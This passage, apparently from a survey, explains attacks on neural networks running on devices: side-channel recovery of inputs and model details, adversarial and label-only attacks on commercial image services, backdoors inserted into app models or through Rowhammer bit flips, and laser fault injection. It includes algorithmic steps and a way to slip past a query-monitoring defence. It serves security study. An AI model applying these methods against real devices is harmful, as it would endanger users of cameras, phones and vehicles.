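| FPGA | Simple five-layer network | Digits | 84.2% | 45.6% |
| FPGA | ResNet18 | Digits | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| FPGA | ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| FPGA | SqueezeNet | Ten kinds of ImageNet photograph | 58.1% | 64.5% |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | LeNet5 | CIFAR-10 | 72.4% | 96.3% |

The attacker does not need the weights, but must be close to the device and have a similar one to practise on. Collecting the practice traces took 2 to 30 hours. When the researchers took apart and remounted the FPGA set-up, accuracy on digits fell only from 84.4% to 80.0%.

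The Raspberry Pi result is surprising because the attack's accuracy in identifying the pictures was far higher than the listed accuracy of the network processing them. The traces may contain information that the network does not use, or the attack's classifier may have learned from something peculiar to the experiment. Repeating the test on a different device would be useful.

The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The researchers slowed the Raspberry Pi's processor to suit their oscilloscope, used a signal from the board's pins to start each recording, and ran one inference at a time on each device. They describe a possible attack with an antenna hidden beside a locked phone that is labelling its owner's photographs, but did not test it on a phone.

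They also recorded traces from a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, running on a Raspberry Pi 5. Longer replies produced longer traces, so an observer could estimate a reply's length. A statistical test could also distinguish the tokens "H" and "Sad", the beginnings of "Happiness" and "Sadness". Telling two known tokens apart is much easier than reading a private conversation.

Some attacks on users don't require a probe. *Shape and Substance* (Hadad and Guri, 2026) studies vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, when they run on ordinary computers. The attacker is a program that runs under the victim's user account without administrator rights.

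The models in this attack divide each picture into a grid that suits its shape and add a small view of the whole picture. A portrait picture with a 1-by-2 grid therefore produces three images to process, and a square one with a 2-by-2 grid produces five. On an Intel computer, portrait pictures took about 48 seconds and square ones about 110, so the attacker could tell them apart every time by measuring how long the processor was busy. An older model that resized every picture to the same square took almost the same time for both shapes.

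To learn about the content, the attacker also counted cache misses, which happen when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. Detailed pictures caused more cache misses than sparse ones. The researchers combined both signals to classify four types of synthetic picture: portrait medical reports, portrait chest X-rays, square encrypted data and square technical drawings. They were right 84% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had used only the shape and guessed between the two types that shared it.

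On an AMD computer with a larger cache, the timing difference remained but the cache signal disappeared. The categories were also convenient, because the researchers gave every X-ray the same shape and drew the pictures themselves. An attacker can read the cache counters only if the computer's settings allow it. On many desktop computers, a program running under the user's account can open the user's files, so an attacker may find it easier to read the picture directly.

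## How can an attacker change a model's decisions or stop it working?

An attacker limited to API access can influence a network's answer only through the input, but one with access to the device may also be able to alter the app around the network, the network's weights, or the calculation while the chip performs it.

### Changing the input

Adversarial examples work through an API and on a device alike. To attack a picture *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker looks for a small change δ that solves this problem:

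maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the network's loss, and ε limits the size of the change, usually by capping how much any single pixel value may change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, no value may change by more than about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

An attacker who knows the weights can calculate the gradient, which shows for each number in the picture whether raising it would increase or reduce the loss. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every number by the full amount in the harmful direction:

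x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

Such small changes work because there are many of them and their effects add up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose raising any one of them by 1 would move the network's score by 0.001, up or down. Moving each number by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score would raise it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.05, or about 7.5. Random noise of the same size would typically change the score by about 0.02, because most of the effects would cancel out.

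An attacker who can only reach a model through an API can't calculate the gradient, but can send slightly different pictures and compare the answers. If the API returns scores, the attacker can try a random change, keep it if the score of the correct label falls, and repeat. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) tested several attacks of this kind on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with ε at 0.05. The Square attack, which changes square patches of the picture, succeeded every time and needed 74 queries on average. An older method that first estimates the gradient took about 1,400.

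One proposed defence multiplies all the network's raw scores by a new random number at each query. This keeps the labels in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change, but the attacker can no longer reliably tell whether a change to the picture helped. With the widest range of random numbers, the Square attack's success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 100% to 48.5%. An attacker can recover some of the lost information by sending each picture several times and averaging the scores. The defence also does little against attacks that use only the label.

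### Attacks that see only the label

A label-only attacker picks a direction, meaning a pattern of pixels to brighten and darken, and measures how far the picture must move in that direction before the label changes. For a direction *v*, this distance is

g(v) = the smallest r > 0 for which the label of x + r × v is not y

The attacker can use repeated halving to find the smallest size at which a pattern of changes to a picture alters the model's label. If a change of 0.08 alters the label and a change of 0.04 does not, the attacker tries 0.06 next. The attacker then reverses the pattern in one part of the picture, keeps the reversal if a smaller change is now enough, and repeats this on smaller and smaller parts until the change is within the limit.

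Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, made this search much more efficient by choosing a better first direction. They break the picture into fine and coarse patterns and favour those that networks tend to be sensitive to. In tests on ResNet-50, the label changed at an average distance of 0.078 along this direction, compared with 0.363 for random noise, so the search starts close to the limit of 0.05.

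One attack fooled ResNet-50 on 55% of pictures within 50 queries and on 97.5% within 1,000. With the 1,000-query limit, half of the successful attacks needed no more than 36 queries. The researchers also attacked four commercial image-labelling services and compared the results with those of ADBA, the strongest earlier method in their tests.

| Service | ADBA: success | ADBA: average queries | New attack: success | New attack: average queries |
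|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 105 | 100% | 20 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 28 | 100% | 19 |
| Tencent | 33% | 26 | 75% | 20 |
| Baidu | 65% | 26 | 90% | 20 |

The query averages include only successful attacks. If each adversarial example takes 20 queries, a customer limited to 1,000 queries a day could make about 50 a day. Query limits that would delay exact extraction for years are therefore almost useless against these attacks.

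A provider can still look for series of nearly identical pictures. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested Blacklight, a system that does this, and it caught their ordinary attack in 76.5% of cases. When they added random noise to each query, Blacklight caught none, and the attack succeeded on 43% of pictures within 100 queries. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, worked better, cutting the success rate within 1,000 queries to about 50% on ImageNet photographs and 21% on the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures.

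These results are for untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack has to produce one particular label, which is harder because the network gives that label to fewer of the pictures near the original. The attackers also set every pixel exactly. Someone showing a printed sign to a car's camera has less control, since distance, angle and light affect the image the network receives.

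On a device, there may be no operator watching the queries. Little research on local inference deals with defences against these attacks. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on the security of on-device models and found that about a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers addressed them.

Some adversarial examples change only a few pixels. Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) report in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* that changing a single pixel fools a classifier on about 30% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and changing up to ten fools it on more than 95%. They also found pictures in which flipping one bit was enough to make the classifier mistake a deer for a cat or a truck for a ship. An attacker who uploads a picture can edit it beforehand, but one who can disturb a camera's memory with a laser might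 make such a change after the camera has taken the picture.

### Replacing the model inside an app

An adversarial example affects one input and leaves the network unchanged. An attacker who can replace the model file can instead add a backdoor, which makes the network behave normally until a chosen trigger appears. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) describes how to do this to a finished model without retraining it or having any of its training data.

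They add two parts to the network. The first is a small detector that estimates the probability that the trigger is in the picture. The second chooses between the network's own answer and one the attacker has fixed in advance. Neural networks have no "if" instruction, so the second part uses multiplication:

output = m × (attacker's answer) + (1 − m) × (network's answer)

*m* is 1 if the detector finds the trigger and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original network gives a picture a 90% probability of being a cat, and the attacker's answer is "dog" with 99% probability. Without the trigger, the answer stays "cat", but when the detector finds it, the first term replaces that answer with "dog".

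The detector has only 30,625 parameters. To train it, the researchers took five photographs of the trigger, varied their size, angle and brightness, and pasted them into thousands of public pictures. To test it, they asked 30 people to photograph the real objects. The detector found an alert icon on a phone screen in 89.3% of the pictures that contained it, a face mask in 73.2%, and a handwritten letter T in 58.1%. The widely quoted success rate of 93.5% is the detector's accuracy on pictures with and without the icon.

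In five common image classifiers, the addition took less than 2 milliseconds per picture and reduced accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. The owner of a smart camera would be unlikely to notice the delay or the loss of accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, a trespasser carries the trigger object past such a camera without setting off the alarm.

Li, Hua and colleagues then tried the attack on 116 Android apps from Google Play. It worked in 54 (46.6%), including finance and medical apps, which means that the altered app ran without crashing. The other 62 attempts failed for these reasons:

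- 34 apps detected or blocked repackaging, for example by checking the developer's digital signature.
- 18 had models that the tool could not decode.
- 8 had models that did not take colour pictures as input.
- 2 used number formats that the detector could not handle.

The researchers could probably fix the last three problems with more programming, so only the checks against repackaging count as real protection. Those checks only protect against attacks that alter the app. If an app downloads its model after installation or keeps it in shared storage, an attacker may be able to replace the model file without altering the app.

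### Spoiling the picture before it reaches the model

An attacker can make a model fail without understanding it. An app prepares a picture before passing it to the network, for instance by resizing it and turning it the right way up. In *Beyond the Model*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) inserted code that interferes with this preparation. The model file stays intact, but the network receives a picture with, for example, the wrong rotation or dimensions.

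The researchers collected 517 apps that use neural networks, 320 of which used ML Kit, Google's machine-learning toolkit. Their tool looked for the functions that create the input picture. It could often recognise these functions even when the developer had disguised their names, because their numerical constants remained. The tool inserted the code in 261 of the 320 apps (81.56%). The researchers then tested a random sample of the altered apps, and most no longer worked properly on any input.

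This attack has a higher success rate than *DeepPayload*'s, but the attacker can't set a secret trigger or choose the model's answer. The feature becomes unreliable for everyone who uses the altered app, and a user would soon notice.

Both experiments count apps that an attacker could alter. To harm someone else, the attacker must still persuade that person to install the altered copy, probably from an unofficial store. People who want to fool an app on their own phone don't have to persuade anyone. For example, an employee could alter an attendance app that recognises faces. Moving the network to a server would prevent the employee from replacing it, but the altered app could still send the server a misleading picture.

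### Choosing which bits to flip

Instead of replacing the whole model, an attacker can change a few bits of its weights. The bit-flip attack resembles an adversarial example, except that it changes the weights and leaves the inputs alone. If W is the original set of weights and W′ the altered set, the attacker tries to

maximise Σ L(M(xᵢ; W′), yᵢ), subject to HD(W′, W) ≤ S

M(xᵢ; W′) is the altered network's output for test input *i*. HD is the Hamming distance between the two sets of weights, and S is the maximum number of bits the attacker can flip.

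The effect of a flip depends heavily on its position. A signed 8-bit number has the value

−128 × b₇ + 64 × b₆ + 32 × b₅ + … + 2 × b₁ + b₀

where each b is 0 or 1. The number +5 is 00000101. Flipping the last bit gives 00000100, which is 4 and hardly matters. Flipping the first gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. If the scale is 0.02, the weight changes from 0.1 to −2.46.

The same kind of error can be far worse in a 32-bit floating-point number. Such a number normally has the value

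(−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + f)

where s is the sign bit, E is the 8-bit exponent and f is the fraction. For 0.5, s and f are 0 and E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit of the exponent gives 11111110, which is 254. The weight becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Multiplied by almost any input, it overwhelms everything else in the neuron's total.

Trained floating-point weights usually have magnitudes below 2, so their top exponent bit is normally 0, and flipping it to 1 can make a weight enormous. According to an overview by Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, Adnan Siraj Rakin and others showed that flipping this bit in one random weight could ruin a ResNet trained on ImageNet. An 8-bit weight can take only 256 values, which limits the damage from a flip, so an attacker has to choose bits more carefully and usually needs several flips.

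Trying every combination is impossible. A version of ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights has about 93 million bits, and there are roughly 6 × 10^93 ways to choose 13 of them. The attack uses gradients to narrow the search:

1. **Rank the bits.** The attacker runs a small set of labelled inputs and calculates how strongly the loss depends on each weight. Multiplying this by the change that a flip would cause gives an estimate of the damage. For a given weight, flipping the top bit changes the value 128 times as much as flipping the bottom one.
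2. **Test the best candidates.** The attacker flips each in a simulation, measures the loss, and flips it back.
3. **Keep the worst flip.** The attacker makes the most damaging change permanent in the simulated copy.
4. **Repeat.** The attacker calculates new gradients for the altered network and continues until they have used all S flips.

According to the overview, Rakin and colleagues simulated an attack in which flipping 13 bits reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. An attacker needs the model's architecture and weights to work out which bits to flip. The simulation doesn't show that anyone can flip those bits in a real machine.

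### Setting bits with a laser

Dumont and colleagues tested this on real hardware, the Cortex-M3 microcontroller described earlier. They fired a laser at its flash memory at the moment the processor read a weight. The light created a small current in the memory cell, which made the chip read a 0 as a 1. The laser could not make it read a 1 as a 0. An attacker could change +5 to −123 by flipping the top bit, but the top bit of a negative weight is already 1, so the laser had no effect on it.

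The stored weight also stayed the same. The error affected only the value the processor had just read, so the attacker had to fire again to affect the next inference.

They first used a network with four hidden neurons that identifies three species of iris from four measurements of a flower. They fired the laser each time the chip read a weight in the hidden layer. Each memory word held four weights side by side, and one laser position hit the same bit in every word, so it could reach only a quarter of the weights. In the worst case, setting five bits reduced accuracy from 96% to 30%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

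The researchers then attacked the network that recognises handwritten digits, whose parameters take up 4,960 bits. They first fired at every weight again, and had to alter 25 bits to cause the largest loss of accuracy. They then adapted the bit-flip search to the laser's limits by considering only bits that were 0 and that the laser could reach from one position. The search picked 20 weights in the same column of memory, and the researchers fired only when the chip read those weights.

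| Bits set to 1 | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 10 | 25% |

Adding more faults had no further effect. The measured results were close to the simulation, so an attacker who has studied the chip can do most of the planning on a computer.

The experiment strongly favored the attacker, though. Dumont and colleagues knew all the weights, had opened the chip, and had the program signal when to fire. They describe themselves as evaluators simulating a worst case. The attack was also untargeted, meaning that it made the network less accurate but didn't control which wrong answers it gave.

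### Skipping an instruction

A fault can also disturb the program. In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) used a laser and an electromagnetic probe to make a Cortex-M4 microcontroller skip a single instruction. The microcontroller ran a network with 70,914 parameters that sorts pictures of clothes into ten kinds. Without faults, the network correctly sorted 77% of the 100 pictures they used.

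One test used a fault to target the instruction that stores a neuron's bias. The fault replaced the bias with a wrong value, which in the simulation was a memory address, a much larger number than any normal bias. The neuron then dominated the next layer. The table shows the accuracy after a fault in each of the first four neurons of the targeted layer.

| Neuron | Accuracy with laser fault | Accuracy with electromagnetic fault |
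|---|---|---|
| First | 37% | 40% |
| Second | 26% | 37% |
| Third | 41% | 56% |
| Fourth | 28% | 35% |

The choice of neuron also affected the answer. A fault in the first neuron made the network classify about half of the pictures as "T-shirt". An attacker can therefore make a particular answer more likely by choosing which neuron to disturb, but can't guarantee it.

In another test, the researchers skipped the instruction that sends the program back to the start of a loop, so that the first layer stopped early. This layer applies 32 small filters to the picture one after another. Stopping after about half of them had little effect, probably because the network had more filters than it needed. Stopping at the first filter did the most damage, reducing accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten kinds of clothes. When the loop stopped near the beginning, the device repeated its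 answer to the previous picture, because the old results were still in memory. At a door with face recognition, an intruder could use this to enter right after an authorised person. The fault would leave no trace once the next picture had overwritten the results.

Faults in ReLU, the step that turns negative numbers into zero, did less harm. The network was still right 74% of the time when the researchers used the laser to skip this step, and 61% of the time when they used electromagnetic pulses.

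Gaine and colleagues put the price of a laser bench at about €100,000 and an electromagnetic one at about €30,000. The electromagnetic method doesn't require opening the chip, but the sensitive area measured only 200 by 100 micrometres on a chip 4 millimetres wide, and the pulses were harder to repeat. With both methods, the test program again signalled when to fire. The researchers suggest that an attacker could instead time the fault from the chip's emissions, since the program's loops leave a recognisable pattern in them.

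### Glitches and attacks on commercial accelerators

Cheaper attacks briefly disturb the chip's power supply or its clock, the regular signal that paces its work. Hommes and colleagues describe a clock glitch by Fukuda and others that skips most of softmax, the final step that converts scores into probabilities. Softmax processes the labels in a loop, one at a time. If the glitch ends the loop after the first label, all the others keep a probability of zero, and the network gives the first label to every input. Lee and others later repeated the attack on a Cortex-M4.

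The attacker can predict the model's answer this way but can't choose it, because the answer is whichever label comes first in the list. That may be harmless if the first label is "T-shirt", or very useful to the attacker if it is "authorised".

Most of these experiments used programs that the researchers could read and modify. Bhasin and Picek attacked a commercial product without such knowledge of its program. Their target was Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, which plugs into a computer and speeds up neural networks. According to Hommes and colleagues, 21% of the electromagnetic injections succeeded, and the resulting misclassifications were repeatable.

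If attempts were independent, at least one in ten tries would succeed about 91% of the time. The attack is therefore good enough for someone who can retry on the same picture, such as an owner attacking their own device, but much less useful for someone who has a single chance to fool a camera as they walk past.

Hommes and colleagues report that Breier and others compared four number formats on real hardware and found 8-bit integers more resistant than floating-point numbers to a single electromagnetic fault. This agrees with the arithmetic for +5 and 0.5. But Dumont and colleagues' experiments used 8-bit weights, so quantization alone doesn't stop an attacker who can place several faults precisely.

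### Flipping bits with software

Rowhammer causes faults without any equipment. Working memory (DRAM) stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the computer normally refreshes it every 64 milliseconds. If a program accesses one row of memory repeatedly, the electrical disturbance makes neighbouring rows leak faster. A bit in those rows can then flip before the next refresh, even if the program has no permission to change it.

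An attacker using Rowhammer needs to run a program on the same machine but doesn't have to be near it. Rowhammer works only on DRAM, so it threatens computers and larger devices that keep weights in DRAM, but not microcontrollers that read weights from flash. *DeepHammer* (2020) used it to flip bits in the weights of quantized networks. This was difficult because the attacker had to flip several chosen bits without flipping others.

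The ONEFLIP attack, described by Li, Meng and colleagues in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025), needs to change only one bit to create a backdoor in a full-precision network, meaning one with floating-point weights. According to the paper's results, as quoted by CISO2CISO, the trigger worked an average of 99.6% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of only 0.06%. In an example from the researchers' slides, a car's network reads ordinary speed-limit signs correctly but mistakes one carrying the trigger for a stop sign.

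Flipping one bit can change a network's answer only for inputs that contain an attacker's trigger. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 for ordinary road signs, and a weight of 0.5 connects it to the label "stop". The attacker flips the lowest bit of the weight's exponent, which changes the weight to 1. Nothing changes for ordinary signs, because 0 multiplied by any weight is 0. But if the attacker designs a trigger that makes the neuron output 20, the neuron now adds 20 to the score for "stop" instead of 10. If the correct label was ahead by 15 before this addition, the altered network answers "stop" and the original would not have. A moderate change suits this purpose better than raising the weight to 1.7 × 10^38, which would disrupt the network whenever the neuron was even slightly active.

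*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a similar one-bit attack, SOLEFLIP, for quantized networks. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that flips one bit in the code that runs the network. Defences that check only the weights can't detect this.

*ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that one-bit attacks are less reliable than they appear. It cites an estimate that only 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, or about 16 in an average page of 32,768 bits. If vulnerable cells were evenly spread, an attacker who needs to flip one particular bit might have to search some 2,000 pages (only about 8 megabytes) to find a vulnerable cell in the right place. The bigger problem for the attacker is that hammering the page may also flip its other vulnerable bits, and one of those could be an exponent bit that ruins the network.

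The vulnerable cells also differ between memory chips, even when the chips are the same product. Roy and colleagues therefore record which bits flip on the target machine and look for a placement of the model's memory pages in which the flips together produce a backdoor. In tests on three DDR4 memory chips with two image classifiers, their trigger worked close to 90% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed above 83%.

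This is lower than ONEFLIP's reported success rate, but the researchers obtained it on several chips and counted the unintended flips. Their attacker has to know the model, study the machine's memory in advance, and influence where the computer places the weights. A Rowhammer attacker has to repeat much of this work for each machine, whereas someone who finds an adversarial example for one phone can try it on every phone with the same model.

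### Temporary and lasting errors

The longer an error lasts, the less often the attacker has to act. For example, an attacker using a laser has to be present for each wrong answer, while a backdoor keeps working after the attacker has installed it and left.

| Attack | What it changes | How long the change lasts | Control over the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The input | One input | Any wrong label, or with more effort a chosen one |
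| *DeepPayload* | The model file | Until someone replaces the file | A chosen label when the trigger appears |
| Dumont and colleagues' laser | Weights as the chip reads them | One reading | More errors, but not chosen ones |
| Gaine and colleagues' skipped instruction | One step of the program | Usually one inference | Sometimes favours one label |
| ONEFLIP | A weight in working memory | Until the computer reloads the weights | A chosen label when the trigger appears |

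Physical faults can also survive a restart. Hommes and colleagues describe an experiment by Goswami and others in which electromagnetic pulses corrupted the weights in an FPGA board's permanent memory and reduced accuracy by up to 40%. Restarting such a device would reload the damaged weights, whereas restarting a computer after a Rowhammer attack loads a clean copy, provided the attacker has not changed the stored file.

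An attacker can lower a model's accuracy or make it give an answer the attacker has chosen. A camera that suddenly mislabels most pictures will attract attention, and its owner may switch it off. A backdoor, which produces the chosen answer when a trigger is present, can stay unnoticed because ordinary tests don't contain the trigger. Hommes and colleagues use a physical fault as the trigger for a backdoor.

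### Making the model slow or stopping it

An attacker can make a model slow or unavailable without making its answers wrong. One way is to send it a sponge example, an input designed to make the network do as much work as possible. Language models are vulnerable to this because they produce one token at a time, so a question that leads to a very long answer takes more time and energy. An attacker can search for such inputs much as in a score-based attack, using response time instead of the score. On a server, the provider pays for the extra electricity, and other customers may have to wait.

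Inputs can greatly affect running time even without an attack. In Hadad and Guri's experiment on an ordinary computer, square pictures took more than twice as long to process as portrait ones. An attacker who knew this could slow the computer down by sending square pictures.

Many image classifiers do the same number of multiplications for every picture, but some phone chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. The saving can be large because ReLU produces many zeros. An attacker can drain the battery faster on phones with these chips, but not on phones whose chips perform every multiplication, by finding pictures that make more neurons positive. Suppose a layer needs a million multiplications and 60% of them involve a zero, so the chip performs 400,000. If a malicious picture reduces the share of zeros to 40%, the chip performs 600,000, which is 50% more. Battery drain increases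 by less than 50%, because the screen, radio and memory also use power.

Delay can be dangerous when a system must answer by a deadline. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each one. In Li, Hua and colleagues' tests, the small classifier MobileNetV2 took 28.7 milliseconds per picture on their computer. That leaves room for the extra millisecond *DeepPayload* adds, but a delay of 5 milliseconds would force a car that relied on such a system to skip pictures or act on old ones. Sang and colleagues designed their tampering to affect speed as well as accuracy.

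Faults can also crash the device. Gaine and colleagues' electromagnetic pulses often froze or restarted the microcontroller while they searched for the sensitive area, and crashes caused some of the drops in accuracy they measured later. They were trying to avoid crashes, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the device would need much less precision.

Such an attacker seldom needs a fault. A burglar who can reach a smart camera can cut its power or cover the lens. Slowing a network through its inputs is more useful when the attacker is far away or wants the victim to think the device is just old or overloaded. On a server, the delay may affect many customers, but the provider can cut off slow requests or add machines, while a phone or car is limited to the processor it has.

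## How does one attack make another easier?

Many attacks need something the attacker doesn't have at the start. A substitute model is more accurate if it resembles the original, the fastest adversarial attacks need gradients, and an attacker who wants to flip a few bits has to know which ones matter.

In *A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) point out that attacks on the abstract algorithm often assume knowledge that an attacker could realistically get only by attacking the software or hardware. Hardware attacks often recover only part of a model, and that part may be useless until the attacker fills in the rest with queries or training. A device exposes the algorithm as well as the software and hardware running it, so an attacker can use what one attack recovers to supply what another is missing.

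### Learning the picture size from the cache

Someone who trains a substitute has to choose its architecture and the size of the pictures it accepts. On a device, another program may be able to discover both through the cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same processor share. *Cache Telepathy* (2018) used cache timing to narrow down a network's possible architectures. Networks spend much of their time multiplying matrices, and common software libraries split each matrix into blocks of a known size, so an attacker who counts the blocks can estimate the size of the matrix.

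*Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method to find the picture size. The paper's program removes a library function from the cache, waits briefly, and times how long it takes to read the function again. A fast read means the network has just used it.

Researchers tested this attack on a desktop processor running ResNet-50 on pictures 128 pixels wide. The program counted 13 blocks of up to 320 rows, and the timing of the last blocks suggested a total of about 4,118 rows. The true number was 4,096, one for each position in a 64-by-64 grid. The first layer moves across the picture two pixels at a time, so the picture is twice as wide as the grid, or 128 pixels. The attack estimated 129. This estimate assumed that the attacker already knew the two-pixel step and the width of the border added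 to the picture.

The researchers then trained substitutes for different picture sizes. The table gives each substitute's accuracy as a share of the original's.

| Picture width | Indoor scenes | Mixed objects | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 22% | 43% | 15% |
| 64 pixels | 78% | 75% | 59% |
| 128 pixels (correct) | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| 129 pixels (the attack's estimate) | 99% | 96% | 87% |
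| 224 pixels | 94% | 97% | 87% |

Using the wrong image size harms the substitute model because the original model resizes every picture before labelling it. If the original labels a small, blurred version of a picture, the substitute learns to give the same label to the sharp version.

Lee and colleagues report an improvement of up to 5.8 times, which Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe as a gain over "blind attacks". The figure comes from the bird classifier, where the estimated size gave 87% and the worst guess gave 15%. But an attacker without a side channel could also have reached 87% by guessing 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers.

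The side channel would help more against a network that takes small pictures. When the original bird classifier took 32-pixel pictures, a substitute that took 224-pixel pictures reached only 15% of its accuracy, compared with 86% for a substitute of the right size. Knowing the size can also reduce the number of queries needed. In some tests, a substitute of the right size did better with 30,000 queries than one of the wrong size did with 90,000. The architecture mattered less, provided the substitute was complex enough. A ResNet-101 substitute copied a VGG16 classifier as accurately as a VGG16 substitute did.

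### Reading the scores behind a label

A developer can hinder score-based attacks by showing only the winning label, but the device still has to calculate a score for every label to find the highest. In *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues recovered these scores from a microcontroller's electromagnetic emissions and used them to make adversarial examples.

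Their target was a Cortex-M7 running an 8-bit network that recognises handwritten digits. Its open-source software, NNoM, loads the ten scores one after another to find the largest, and each load leaks information about the score. The attack has four steps:

1. **Practise on a similar device.** The attacker installs NNoM on the same type of board and records traces with known scores. Networks usually give most labels low scores, so the researchers changed the program to produce all possible values equally often. They recorded 1.9 million traces and trained a second neural network to recognise the scores.
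2. **Read the target's scores.** The attacker sends the target the same picture several times and gives the traces to the second network. Five traces were enough to recover all ten scores.
3. **Estimate the gradient.** The attacker raises and lowers a pixel by a small amount, *h*, and compares the results. If f is the quantity the attacker wants to change, its slope is roughly (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h.
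4. **Change the picture and repeat.** The attacker continues until the device gives a wrong label.

One adversarial example could take up to 50,000 traces with a limit of 10,000 rounds, and some pictures needed more than 10,000 rounds. The researchers also had the program signal when the final step began, although they thought this step was easy to recognise in the trace.

For comparison, they trained a substitute with the target's architecture, using 10% of the training data and the target's labels. Only 56.61% of the adversarial examples made on the substitute also fooled the target. The side-channel attack's rate was 100% by definition, because the attacker tests each example on the target while making it. The side-channel examples also changed the pictures more, by an average distance of 7.54 compared with 5.80 for the substitute's.

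The substitute needed only 6,000 queries. After practising, an attacker can reuse the second network against other models that run on the same software and type of board, without knowing their architectures.

Coqueret and colleagues did not compare their attack with label-only methods, one of which has since fooled commercial image services with about 20 queries per picture. An attacker who can see the label and only wants to change it would probably find a label-only method easier. Recovered scores are more useful if the device acts on a label without displaying it, or if the attacker wants the scores for another purpose, such as membership inference. They are probably too coarse for the exact extraction methods, which need outputs far more precise than 8 bits.

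### Getting gradients from a phone's model

An attacker who has copied a model file may still be unable to calculate gradients with it, because phone software such as LiteRT only runs networks forwards, from input to output, and calculating a gradient requires working backwards through the layers. Earlier attackers often looked for a similar public model and used its gradients instead.

REOM, the converter described in *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models*, makes this unnecessary. It converts the phone's model to ONNX, an exchange format, and then to PyTorch, a framework that can calculate gradients. Existing tools could convert only 16 of the 244 models in the study. REOM also converts the 8-bit weights and replaces unsupported operations with simpler ones. For an operation the developer invented, it looks for a standard one with a similar name and checks whether the two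 give similar outputs.

This raised the number of converted models to 226. All 18 failures involved custom or outdated operations. For most models, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than a thousandth of their range.

The researchers made adversarial examples on the converted copies of nine image classifiers and tried them on the originals. As a baseline, they adapted similar public models and used those in place of the converted copies. For five of the nine classifiers, the table shows how often the attacks caused a wrong label. The size of a change is the total distance between the altered picture and the original.

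| Classifier | Substitute, change of 1.0 | Converted copy, change of 0.01 | Converted copy, change of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 10.23% | 89.03% | 99.65% |
| Plants | 41.40% | 72.31% | 99.92% |
| Birds | 27.72% | 56.00% | 99.49% |
| Sign language | 12.42% | 0.60% | 100% |
| Skin cancer | 3.02% | 1.91% | 100% |

The paper's best-known result, a rise in attack success from 10.23% to 89.03%, comes from the ImageNet classifier. The more successful attack used a change one hundredth the size of the other's. Changes that small hardly ever worked on the sign-language and skin-cancer classifiers. But with changes of equal size, attacks made using the converted copies worked much better than those made using the substitutes on all nine classifiers. At a distance of 1.0, attacks using the copies succeeded at least 96% of the time, while those using the substitutes never exceeded 42%.

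Gradients also gave the attacker more control over which wrong label the model produced. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, it succeeded on 72% to 99.9% of pictures at this distance using the converted copies, and on no more than 11% using the substitutes.

A file can be useful even if the attacker doesn't convert it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that compares an app's model with public ones to find the model the developer probably started from. In all ten apps tested, adversarial examples made on that public model were more than three times as successful as blind attacks.

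### Completing a partly recovered model

Faults can reveal weights as well as change them. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models*, used the laser effect that makes a microcontroller read a 0 as a 1 but leaves a 1 unchanged. If the output changes when the attacker targets a bit, the bit was 0. If the output stays the same, either the bit was already 1 or the error was too small to affect it.

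The attacker can often resolve this doubt by looking at the other bits of the same weight. Suppose the weight is 125, or 01111101 in binary. Changing the second-to-last bit from 0 to 1 adds 2, and the output changes. If any of the five bits to its left were 0, changing it to 1 would add at least 4, which should also affect the output. The output stays the same when the attacker tries to set those five bits to 1, so they are probably all 1 already. Setting the sign bit changes the weight from 125 to −3, which changes the output, so the attacker learns that the sign bit was 0. Only the last bit remains unknown, so the weight is 124 or 125.

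An attacker learns much more from inputs the network is uncertain about, because a small error in a weight rarely changes the rounded scores when the network is certain of its answer. In tests on a network that classifies small photographs, the average input revealed 55,388 bits when the network was uncertain, compared with 1,656 when it was certain.

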